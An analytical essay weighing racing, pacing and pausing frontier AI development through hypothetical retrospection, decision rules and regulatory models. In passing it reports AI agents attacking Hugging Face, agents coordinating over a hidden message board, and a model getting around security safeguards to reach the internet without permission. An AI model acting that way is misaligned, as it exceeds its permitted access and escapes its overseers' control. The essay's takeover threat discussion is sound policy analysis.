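| Option | Takeover | Rival dominates | Benefits lost | Safe transition | Highest grade |
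|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Continue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pace | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unilateral pause | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Coordinated pause | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If a takeover happens, B assigns little blame for any option, because the chooser had grounds for thinking it unlikely. B still gives accelerating, continuing and pacing a 1, because the chooser kept building despite the warnings. A unilateral pause also gets a 1, because it left others free to build. B gives a coordinated pause a 0, as A did.

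B is much harsher if a rival dominates. Accelerating gets a 0 because the chooser did everything possible to stay ahead. Continuing gets a 1 because the chooser could have gone faster when so much was at stake. Pacing gets a 2 for giving up months of the lead. Both kinds of pause get a 3, because the unilateral pause let the rival catch up unopposed and the coordinated pause made a country's freedom depend on inspectors.

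If benefits are lost, accelerating and continuing get a 0 because they delayed nothing. Pacing gets a 1 for a fairly short delay. The pauses get a 2 because they made patients wait longer because of a danger that B thinks was slight. After a safe transition, every option gets a 0, since B doesn't regard racing as a reckless gamble and has already counted the harm of waiting under lost benefits.

For B, accelerating and continuing tie at 1, while both of A's preferred options do worse.

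### Which beliefs reverse the result

A and B disagree about how likely a takeover is and about whether a defeated country could recover. Suppose the belief about recovery determines the grades for a rival's victory, and the belief about takeover determines all the others. Combining the two tables then gives these winners, with their highest grades in brackets:

| | A defeated country could recover | Defeat would be permanent |
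|---|---|---|
| Takeover is a serious danger | Pace, coordinated pause (1) | Pace (2) |
| Takeover is unlikely | Accelerate, continue, pace (1) | Accelerate, continue (1) |

With these grades, racing is among the best options only for someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely. Even someone who fears a rival gives racing a 3 if they also take the risk of a takeover seriously. Fear of permanent defeat rules out a coordinated pause. Someone with both fears should choose pacing, though they would have a lot to justify if the rival won.

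Pacing does well in three of the four cases partly because it is a compromise. Compromises seldom get the highest grade in any future, and the fallback depends only on the highest grade. Pacing also has to make a real difference to do well. If it meant only a 14-day wait for each new model, A should grade it like continuing, with a 3 after a takeover, and the coordinated pause would win alone.

The beliefs must be justified as well as sincere. B would have to explain why a takeover isn't a serious danger, despite the incidents of 2026 and METR's doubts about whether anyone would notice a higher risk. A would have to explain why a country could recover from a rival with far better AI.

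### Amodei's case for pacing over pausing

In November, Amodei gave three reasons against stopping or pausing, which together cover three of the four futures. He said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which concerns the future where a rival wins. He also said that stopping would deprive people of AI's great benefits. He believes developers can build AI safely, so a takeover is avoidable without a stop. But he thinks they need to slow down enough to steer at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey."

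The comparison depends mostly on the claim about safety. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, extra time makes the transition safer, and pacing deserves its low grade after a takeover. Mowshowitz fairly complains that Amodei's essay gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. It's reasonable to believe that careful work lowers the risk, but the remaining risk could still be large.

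Amodei's version of pacing also includes the power to stop particular models. In Parekh's summary, the proposed law would let the government or licensed testers block internal training as well as releases. Capability thresholds would prevent developers from training or deploying a model whose safety and security had not kept up with its abilities. If the thresholds were strict and safety research went badly, frontier development could stall for years. Amodei and people who want a pause therefore disagree partly about who has to prove their case. Under Amodei's law, development would continue unless a model failed, whereas a pause would last until someone showed that resuming was safe.

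Amodei also wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give it more time to deliberate. The extra time would help answer objections from people who never agreed to the risk, provided governments consulted them.

### The case for a full stop

Häggström compares the situation to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. Slowing down only delays the fall unless the driver uses the extra time to find out where the edge is. Amodei thinks researchers can use the time this way because they learn so much from today's models.

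The AI Futures Project makes a more detailed objection. Lifland writes that the group doesn't think the world is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. In its view, making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. It recommends this sequence:

1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious.
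2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race whatever happens, it resumes development as slowly as it can without losing, and looks for ways to slow China down.

This plan addresses much of Amodei's objection about authoritarian states, because the pause ends if China refuses to cooperate. People still disagree about how much safety research can achieve in the time that a lead allows. If an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei thinks, the United States could pace without an agreement and later defend that choice. If reducing the risk that much would take ten years, pacing alone would leave most of the danger in place, and a government that had not tried for an agreement would find that choice very hard to defend after a takeover.

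Other critics want to ban recursive self-improvement. More than 100 protesters demanded such a ban outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. A ban on self-improvement is narrower than a full stop, because people could still build better models themselves. It would work like very strict pacing, and might deserve a lower grade than a pause if benefits came late.

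### The case for no slowdown

Jensen Huang, who headed Nvidia until he resigned in November, told CBS News that the United States should move "as fast as we can" without releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. But a check before release can come too late, as it would have for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Huang also put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suggested that AI leaders who warn of one must have ulterior motives, as Hong reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to race, so the same suspicion could apply to Huang.

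Accelerating gets a 1 from B only because a takeover is possible, even if unlikely. If someone could justifiably believe that a takeover was impossible, that grade would fall to 0, and accelerating would be defensible in every future without the fallback. But nobody could justify such certainty in 2026, when even METR's reviewers agreed only tentatively that the risk was low.

Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, argues instead that speed itself provides security, and that once AI builds AI, speed, security and safety become one strategy. One of his examples is an investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre operator, let Nvidia chips reach China, which the company denies. If it did, the obvious remedy is to enforce export controls better, since building faster would not make those chips less useful to China.

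### Can a government limit both the danger and the delay?

Pacing deserves its low grades only if it keeps the danger small without giving up the lead. Gan models when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe in any month and a limit on how late development may run.

In the model, a laboratory divides its growing computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. The monthly danger is

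(danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S grows by about 0.69, the danger halves. Development covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. That takes 18 months at full speed. The regulator allows a delay of 12 months, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of China's catch-up time, so development may last at most 30 months. The ceiling is about 5% a month for the whole industry.

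Gan then works out how productive safety research must be:

1. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers therefore have to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
2. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. Before rounding, all of them take 17.2 months.
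3. The regulator has 30 months, so the promises can survive somewhat lower productivity. But if it is below 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the assumed value, no policy can keep both.

The 0.57 is a bare minimum, because at that productivity no computing power is left for building the more capable models. Gan also describes a policy that would work in practice if productivity were at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, against 75% in Gan's full-speed scenario. Customers lose all the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13% of it over five years. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say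 whether any policy would keep both promises.

These figures are much less reliable than they look. The 75% comes from an example whose numbers the AI Futures Project chose to illustrate a proposal. Gan derives the assumed productivity from the same example, in which careful regulation cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, so the 0.57 also depends on guesses. Lower starting risks, such as 25% or 5%, would not change the 0.57 if the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion. The model also omits the rival, so the 12 months stay fixed whatever China builds or steals in the meantime.

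The model is more useful for seeing what happens when safety research disappoints. If the research is half as productive as assumed, a regulator who keeps to the ceiling has to accept a delay of 25 months. If it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months, which gives the rival plenty of time to take the lead. If the regulator instead fixes how much computing power goes to each use, the dates stay the same, but the risk of a takeover is higher than planned. Slowing down could even do harm if safety research achieved nothing, since one such rule would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because people would spend longer running dangerous models.

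So two governments that both choose pacing may face quite different complaints. One that sets a strict ceiling is more exposed if a rival wins, and one that sets fixed shares of computing power is more exposed if AI takes over. Even an 8% risk would be hard to defend to people who never agreed to it. By comparison, the AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

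### Options that nobody can choose alone

A company can't choose the coordinated pause in the tables on its own, and some customers dispute its right to agree with competitors even to slow down. In September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite the July statement by laboratory employees.

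The plaintiffs object only to what they call "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to start giving the public more confidence in its safety. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

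A lawsuit doesn't prove that an agreement would be illegal, but a company can reasonably say that it feared being sued. It can't use that fear to excuse not taking steps that the plaintiffs accept, such as slowing down alone or asking Congress for a waiver. After a takeover, a company that had done neither could hardly blame antitrust law for its speed.

A company's realistic option is to seek a coordinated pause while doing something else. If the others refuse, the company should get the grades for whatever it did while it waited. Under A's grades, a company that asked for a pause while continuing at full speed would still get a 3 after a takeover, because asking changed nothing. One that asked while pacing would get at most a 1 in any future. So A's tie disappears when a company is choosing, and pacing is the best option it can bring about alone.

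A coalition of all the leading states can still choose the coordinated pause, so the tie remains for it. The US government is in between because it can order American companies to pause but needs China's consent for a joint pause. If the government refuses to give companies legal permission to coordinate, it shares the blame for their failure to agree.

There may also be a better way to pause alone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop training frontier models, or stop capability research altogether, and resume if nobody follows. The company would move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. If the company resumed before it lost much of its lead, A might lower the grade for a rival's victory from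 2 to 1, which would bring this kind of pause level with pacing.

Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but opposes a strategy that relies mainly on getting companies to stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026) takes Irving's side in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He argues that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, though he thinks the practical differences between the two camps are smaller than they appear.

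Irving doubts that it would be easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do, because the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors had really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. His own proposal has the same difficulty, since a company that has paused must judge whether the others are following or only talking about it, and it will be losing customers while it decides.

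### Measures that help in several futures

Some measures make nearly every option easier to defend, so a chooser can adopt them without first settling the dispute between A and B.

Embedded evaluators are a good example. If AI takes over, a developer that let them in can at least show that it looked for the danger and didn't rely on its own judgement. If models prove safer than people feared, the evaluators can say so early, so that patients don't wait longer than necessary. After a safe transition, their records would help show whether the developer had been careful or lucky. They help less against a foreign rival, since they can't see inside its laboratories, and each person given access to a company's secrets is another who could leak them. A developer that refuses them would still struggle to explain why, given that Anthropic has managed to work with them.

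Better security helps against both a rival and an AI takeover, because a weakness that lets a hacker into a system may also let an AI out. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. We can't tell much from the number about how serious the issues were, but it suggests there were many to fix. Even B, who wants to race, should favour this work, since a stolen model is as useful to the thief as one they built themselves.

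Verification makes a coordinated pause possible and pacing more credible. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring each company to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety research and to publish the results. Companies would then have little reason to pass off capability research as safety research, because competitors could use their findings. The group recommends trying out a minimum of roughly 5 to 20% now, so that an effective version is ready when the government needs it. It thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement would be enough within the United States, but an agreement with China would also need checks built into the hardware. If governments never use these tools, they will have wasted some money, which is a minor complaint in any of the four futures.

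Developers can also decide in advance when to stop and when to start again. In a June report, Anthropic admitted that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, notes in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that the report specifies none of these, and asks what a pause without such terms would achieve.

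Suppose a company announced that it would stop training if a model escaped from a test and nobody could explain how. It would resume when outside evaluators confirmed that they understood the cause, or when a less careful rival came within three months of catching up. Stopping would reduce the danger of a takeover, the evaluators' verdict would keep the pause from lasting decades, and resuming when a rival came close would protect the company's lead. Announcing the terms in advance would also show that the company hadn't made up its reasons afterwards. But if the rival came close before anyone understood the escape, the company would resume with a model it had good reason to fear, and it should say beforehand why it would accept that.

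Companies have so far stopped without publishing terms like these. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic said it would extend its six-week delay if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. That leaves Anthropic to judge its own progress just when a longer delay would be most expensive. Anthropic could make the promise much easier to defend by stating now what progress it requires and letting its embedded evaluators decide whether it has met that standard.

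## Where the method cannot separate the options

Grader A, who fears a takeover, gave accelerating a 3 if AI takes control and a 2 if the transition goes well. But the developer made the same decision on the same evidence in both futures. If the decision was equally wrong in both, A's two grades should match, and so should those of anyone else who uses the method, leaving no differences to compare across futures.

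### Does looking back add anything?

This objection has four steps:

1. Whether a decision was defensible depends on the chooser's options, information and values.
2. Hypothetical retrospection fixes all three at the time of choice. The chooser may not appeal to facts learned later or values acquired later.
3. So nothing that differs between one future and another can change the verdict.
4. A decision that is defensible in one future is therefore defensible in all of them, and "defensible in every branch" means only "defensible now".

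Hansson anticipates the objection, asking why anyone should go mentally "forwards and backwards" in time instead of reasoning directly about the options. If the objection is right, the unacceptability of an option, u(a, b), would be the same in every branch b, and taking its largest value across branches would change nothing. The fallback would then reduce to the obvious advice to choose the least unacceptable option.

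He replies that imagined hindsight adds "seriousness and concreteness" to moral reflection, and so can change its result. In saying this, he concedes most of the logical point, since someone who had already thought hard enough about each option would gain nothing from the exercise. His claim is still plausible about real people. An executive who has read "5%" in a risk assessment may think differently after drafting the statement they would make to the victims. But vividness can also mislead. A takeover should not get more weight just because it is easier to picture than millions of separate deaths from diseases that AI might have cured.

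The program that Kolker and colleagues wrote is a useful check, because a computer gains nothing from vividness. In three of their tests with the automated library, only consequences counted. If the student's passing is worth 1, the expected values and the program's choices were:

| Harm if other students find out | Recommend the book | Ignore the book | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
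| 1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |

With a single scale of value and no ties, looking back gives the same answer as calculating expected value in advance. A complaint against an action succeeds only if some alternative had an expected value at least as high, so no complaint against the best action can succeed. Every worse action has at least one outcome that gives grounds for complaint. The program departed from expected value only when the researchers added a rule against misusing data, and that rule would have counted against recommending the book even without looking back.

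Kolker and colleagues say their procedure differs from analysing the consequences directly because it lets a machine justify its choices as well as make them, and because people find it easier to make judgments this way. Both are advantages, but neither shows that hypothetical retrospection changes which option is right.

### The "new light" after an accident

Hansson's description of accidents is hard to reconcile with a verdict that stays the same whatever happens. He writes that after an accident we thought very improbable, we "see what we did before in a new light". He expects that a decision which would have been acceptable without the accident may be unacceptable after it. Otherwise the fallback would have no dilemma to resolve. But if the chooser may use only the information available when the decision was made, it isn't obvious why the accident would change the judgment.

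The accident may show what the chooser should have known. Suppose investigators find a corroded valve that anyone could have inspected. The information was available all along, so counting it against the owner breaks none of Hansson's rules. Imagining an accident can prompt the owner to inspect the valve, but it can't reveal the corrosion.

This seems to me the wrong place to dismiss the method, since looking at the valve changes what the owner knows before deciding.

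An OpenAI executive who had imagined explaining an attack by the company's agents might have asked how the agents could communicate, and found the shared message board that the company discovered only afterwards. But imagining the accident helps very little unless it leads someone to investigate, and no one can inspect a model that does not exist yet.

Grades that differ between futures could also make sense if a grade measures how well the chooser can answer the people harmed in that future. The options, information and values stay the same, but the person complaining changes. A government that raced might have a good answer for a patient and a bad one for a family killed in a takeover. Hansson hints at this when he compares the effects of retrospection to those of considering a decision from other people's perspectives.

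On this reading, step 3 of the objection fails. A can give accelerating a 3 after a takeover and a 2 after a safe transition because the dead have more to complain about than people who were only endangered. Someone who thinks luck can't affect how wrong a decision was will still reject the difference. A chooser could also answer the complaints of both groups now, without imagining a future date. Imagining the futures would mainly help the chooser remember everyone who might complain.

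### Every option can point to another future

Hansson allows someone looking back from one branch to appeal to the others, as the factory owner does when the alarm never goes off. In a later paper, Kolker and colleagues describe a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company is not to blame, because it accepted a reasonable risk for a good purpose. If it makes the beauty product, people can complain that it passed up the chance to save lives.

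Both sides of the dispute over AI can offer the same kind of defence. If racing ends in an AI takeover, the government that raced can say it was trying to prevent a rival's permanent victory, and if pausing ends in a rival's victory, the government that paused can say it was trying to prevent a takeover. To decide which defence is better, we need to know which danger was more serious when the governments chose, and they already disagreed about that.

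How well someone can defend a choice afterwards depends heavily on the size of the chances. Kolker and colleagues retell an example from Hansson's 2013 book in which someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If they toss and lose, they can still defend their choice, because they had an even chance of something far better than an apple. The defence is much weaker if they gave up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of the holiday. Kolker and colleagues conclude that expected utility "clearly has a part to play", even though it is hard to calculate.

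Their program can put some values in a higher class that takes priority however unlikely the outcome. If extinction were in that class, a policy that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would beat every other policy, even if it left billions of people in poverty. Few people would accept that, so the appeal to other futures needs some way to weigh small chances of terrible outcomes against large chances of less terrible ones. Hansson leaves this to the chooser's judgement.

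His rules exclude some appeals to other futures. The future must have been plausible at the time, and the option must have been a sensible way to prepare for it. A government that raced but left its models easy to steal can hardly claim that it was guarding against a rival, and a coalition that paused without doing any safety research can hardly claim that it was preventing a takeover. The method is therefore fairly useful for condemning careless versions of both policies, but much less useful for choosing between a careful race and a careful pause.

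### When uncertainty permits everything

Hansson calls his principle of moral leeway "uncertainty transduction", because uncertainty about the facts turns into freedom in deciding what to do. He gives the example of a man buying his wife a theatre ticket for her birthday. If the man knows which of two plays she would prefer, he will probably feel obliged to choose it, but if he has only a vague idea, he may feel free to choose the one he would like to see himself.

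Expert estimates of the chance of a takeover differ by far more than the husband could be wrong about a play. Without a limit, the principle would let one government race and another pause without either doing wrong. A government could even choose the policy its donors preferred, just as the husband chooses what he prefers.

The husband risks only a dull evening, mostly for himself and his wife, but Hansson gives no rule for when high stakes cancel the extra freedom. Without one, a government can cite the uncertainty if it wants to race or the stakes if it wants to pause.

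Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, argued in July 2026 that politicians can't treat "we don't know" as permission to assume whatever they like. He imagines a town near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others think an eruption is ten or more years away. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them, rather than pick the forecast it prefers.

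On Ord's view, people have more to do when they are uncertain. This is a better guide than Hansson's principle when other people's lives are at stake, and it counts against any government that prepares for only one future. But it doesn't settle the choice between racing and pausing, because a laboratory can't both train its next model and refrain from training it, whereas the town can both plan an evacuation and build earthworks.

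### Takeover and permanent domination on one scale

Suppose a government thinks racing might end in a takeover and pausing might end in permanent rule by a rival. Neither option is acceptable in every future, so the government has to use the fallback. Let T be how unacceptable racing is when judged after a takeover, and D how unacceptable pausing is when judged after the rival's victory. If neither option is more unacceptable in any other future, the government should pause if T is larger and race if D is larger.

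The fallback needs only the order of T and D, not exact numbers, but people dispute that order. A takeover might kill everyone, including the people who would have lived under the rival. Permanent domination would leave people alive, but perhaps without any hope of freedom for their descendants. Someone might also think that a government is more to blame for helping to build a dangerous system than for failing to stop a tyrant. Hansson's method gives the government a reason to consider all these points, but no way to combine them into an overall judgment.

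Philosophers have tried to add up such considerations when a decision-maker is unsure which moral theory is right. One proposal is to score how strongly each theory supports an option, multiply each score by one's confidence in the theory, and choose the option with the highest total. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) examines this proposal using the example of a government considering a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic. The figures in brackets are the government's confidence in each theory.

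| | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

A full lockdown comes out ahead. But moral theories usually rank options without scoring them, so nothing in libertarianism determines whether having no lockdown should score 60 or 120. If we double all the libertarian scores, having no lockdown wins with 38. If we use only the rankings, giving 3 points to the option each theory ranks first, 2 to the second and 1 to the last, a partial lockdown wins with 2.3, against 2.0 for a full one and 1.7 for none. Each way of scoring leads to a different policy, although the government's moral beliefs are the same in all three cases.

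Van de Poel rejects this kind of calculation for decisions about acceptable risk. He doubts that the theories share a scale, and he objects that a government could not justify the result to the public by giving its moral reasons. He recommends looking for a policy that fits one's principles and one's judgements about particular cases, and revising any of these where they conflict. This approach is similar to Hansson's framework for moral argument and has the same limitation, which is that two governments could each reach a coherent position, one favouring racing and the other pausing.

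He also lists nine principles that philosophers and risk analysts have proposed for judging risks. One allows a risk to the extent that people could reverse, repair or compensate the harm. A takeover and permanent domination both fail that test, so the principle can't rank them. Another concerns whether the person imposing the risk gains arbitrary power over other people's safe options. This counts heavily against a company that races without public control, but also against a government that would use a pause to entrench itself.

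### A catastrophe for every option

Hansson tells the chooser to look for the future in which each option would be hardest to defend. For racing, this is likely to be a takeover. For a unilateral pause, it might be permanent rule by a rival that never stopped. A secret project could defeat a coordinated pause and might lead to either of these outcomes. Pacing could fail because the limit was too loose or the lead too short.

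Hansson calls this search "refutationist". A test of rival scientific hypotheses is useful if some hypotheses pass and others fail. Here every option fails, so we have to use the fallback and face the problem of comparing T and D.

Probability should help separate the options, because it factors into Hansson's grades. If someone opposes a pause because only superintelligence could deflect a particular asteroid, we can reply that such an asteroid is extremely unlikely to arrive during the pause. But people disagree about which AI futures are far-fetched. Jensen Huang puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, so he would leave a takeover out of the search, while Paul Christiano would put it near the top of the list.

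The search also has no natural end date. For an ordinary decision, Hansson can reasonably expect the differences between branches to fade. Suppose opening a factory raises a town's chance of prospering by 10 percentage points, and other events halve this difference every decade. After 50 years, only about 0.3 points remain (10/2^5).

Suppose that racing raises the chance of human extinction by 10 percentage points. After 50 years, the difference is still 10 points, or slightly less if something else might have killed everyone in the meantime. Nothing that happens later can bring people back. The same goes for rule by a government that nobody could ever overthrow. So someone deciding the pace of AI can't count on distant effects to fade.

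It is also hard to find a fair date for comparing the options. In Hansson's lottery example, that date comes after the draw, but AI development may have no equivalent event. A powerful system that had behaved well for twenty years might still be waiting for a better opportunity to take control, so people who raced could not be sure even then that they had been lucky.

Looking further ahead means considering people who have not been born. There could be so many of them that a tiny change in the chance of extinction would outweigh everything that happens to people alive now. Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence changes a great deal if future people count even slightly. Hansson's method leaves the chooser to decide whether and how much they should count, which is a question about values.

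### Three other rules and one example

Other decision rules give a definite answer once someone supplies the numbers. Suppose a government must either race or pause, and alignment will turn out to be either hard or easy. The values in this table are invented, and higher is better.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −100 | +70 |
| Pause | −20 | −30 |

Racing is disastrous if alignment is hard and very good if it is easy. Pausing is moderately bad in both cases, and slightly worse if alignment is easy, because the delay was unnecessary.

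Under maximin, the government compares the worst results. These are −100 for racing and −30 for pausing, so it should pause.

Minimax regret instead compares options by how far each falls short of the best one available. If alignment is hard, pausing is best and racing falls short by 80. If alignment is easy, racing is best and pausing falls short by 100. Under this rule, the government should choose the option with the smallest maximum shortfall, which is racing.

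To maximise expected value, the government needs the probability p that alignment is hard. Racing is then worth −100p + 70(1 − p), or 70 − 170p. Pausing is worth −20p − 30(1 − p), or −30 + 10p. Racing is better if

70 − 170p > −30 + 10p,

which means that p must be below 100/180, or about 0.56.

Three respectable rules therefore lead to conflicting choices on the same four numbers. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) explains why this is common. The paper is mainly about how people and machines cope with missing data, but it begins with two general steps for deciding under uncertainty. The first is to discard any option that another option equals or beats in every case, and beats in at least one. Almost everyone accepts this step. The second is to choose among the remaining options, and Dominitz and Manski think the ways of doing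 this are at best "reasonable".

The first step eliminates neither racing nor pausing, because each has the better result in one column of the table. It might eliminate a race with poor security. If theft lowered the two results of racing to −120 and +50, a secure race would be better whether alignment was hard or easy, provided the table's results for racing already account for the downsides of security. Hypothetical retrospection can therefore rule out careless versions of an option without settling the choice between the careful ones.

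Adding pacing as a compromise changes the result again. Suppose pacing is worth −50 if alignment is hard and +40 if it is easy. Pausing still has the best worst case, but pacing has by far the smallest maximum regret, since it is only 30 worse than the best option in either case. Pacing also has the highest expected value if p is between 0.375 and 0.70.

The values matter even more than the choice of rule. A value of −100 for the case where alignment is hard and racing leads to extinction may be much too mild compared with +70. With −10,000 instead, minimax regret favours pausing over racing, and so does expected value unless the probability that alignment is hard is below about 1%. People who seem to disagree about decision theory may instead disagree about how bad extinction would be.

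### Regret is a poor guide in two ways

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse the ranking of the others. For example, we can add to the original table a permanent ban on advanced AI, worth +10 if alignment is hard and −100 if it is easy. Racing now falls short by as much as 110, because the ban replaces pausing as the best option if alignment is hard. Pausing still falls short by at most 100, and the ban by at most 170. By this rule, the government should now pause instead of race, even though the only change is the addition of a ban that ranks below both.

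Hansson's method also compares options. As Kolker and colleagues put it, choosing A means choosing A instead of B. This often makes sense. If engineers invent a reliable way to verify a pause, racing becomes harder to defend because there is now a better alternative. It makes less sense for racing to become harder to defend because of an alternative the chooser had good reason to reject. Hansson avoids the worst of this problem by asking for moral reasons instead of subtracting numbers, but a chooser could still make a favoured policy look moderate by listing extreme ones beside it.

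Ord gave a more practical warning about regret in July. Among the mistakes people make when they plan around AI forecasts, he includes choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact. Someone might avoid a five-year project for fear of feeling like a "chump" if powerful AI makes it obsolete halfway through. But if the project would otherwise have ten times the impact of the alternative, it is still worth five times as much even if that possibility halves its expected value.

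Hansson would agree with part of this, because he also separates feeling regret from having chosen wrongly. But his fallback, like the plan Ord criticises, bases the decision on the future in which a choice looks worst, even if the choice would do a great deal of good in the others.

Ord's warning applies better to careers than to the pace of AI. He wants the people working on AI safety to spread their efforts, with some preparing for AI that arrives soon and others for AI that takes decades. If one project fails, others may succeed. The world can't spread its efforts like this when deciding whether to risk a takeover, because one takeover would ruin every other project. Maximising impact doesn't necessarily favour racing either, and Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence.

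### What the numbers leave out

Two governments might both race and accept the values in the first table. One tests its models carefully, asks its rival for an agreement and publishes the evidence. The other cancels the tests because it fears the results. If the numbers are the same, maximin, minimax regret and expected value can't distinguish the two governments. Under Hansson's method, the second government would have a poor defence of its conduct in every future, including the one in which all goes well.

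The table also doesn't show who receives the +70 and who suffers the −100. If shareholders in one country collect most of the benefits and everyone in the world bears the danger, most people outside that country have a strong complaint. Hansson's method takes that complaint into account. It also covers broken promises and deception along the way, which a table of final results leaves out.

Someone who prefers numbers could subtract points for deception or unfairness, but deciding how many would take moral judgement. Hypothetical retrospection is more useful for making that judgement than for settling disagreements that remain afterwards.

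One clear advantage of the numbers is that they show where a disagreement lies. If one official using the table puts the chance that alignment is hard at 30% and another puts it at 70%, they can discuss the evidence for each figure. With Hansson's method, one may just say that racing would be indefensible after a takeover and the other that it wouldn't. When Kolker and colleagues set out to program the method, they found that Hansson's book gave no steps for comparing branches, so they had to supply their own, and officials would have to do the same.

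### A speed limit that is safe against the worst case

Caution about the worst case can lead to a more definite policy than Hansson's. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator who oversees a firm developing a new technology. The technology may be good or dangerous, and scaling it up is irreversible. People learn about it both by scaling it up, which risks harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits.

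Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. They also assume that it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it gets more than its share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo then look for the policy with the best guaranteed result for society, whatever the firm knows and wants within these limits.

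Their answer is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the scale of the technology at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows by then. The firm may choose any scale up to that cap.

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose the next increase in scale is worth +10 to society if the technology is good and −40 if it is dangerous. For the firm, these outcomes are worth +20 and −20 respectively. For simplicity, the example leaves out the value of learning more by waiting.

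1. The regulator puts the chance of danger at 30%. The increase is then worth −5 to society (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40) but +8 to the firm (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20). The firm wants to go ahead, and the cap stops it.
2. After a year of research, the regulator puts the chance at 10%. The increase is now worth +5 to society, so the regulator raises the cap.
3. The firm has private evidence that the chance is really 60%. The increase is worth −4 to the firm, so it holds back without being told to. It is worth −20 to society, so society is glad that it does.

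The third step explains why the regulator shouldn't force or pay the firm to go faster. If even a firm that is fond of risk slows down, it has probably learned something that would also worry everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit achieves the best possible guarantee. They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, it is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator will always want to stick to later. This is an advantage over promises to pause later, which a government may break once the pause becomes expensive.

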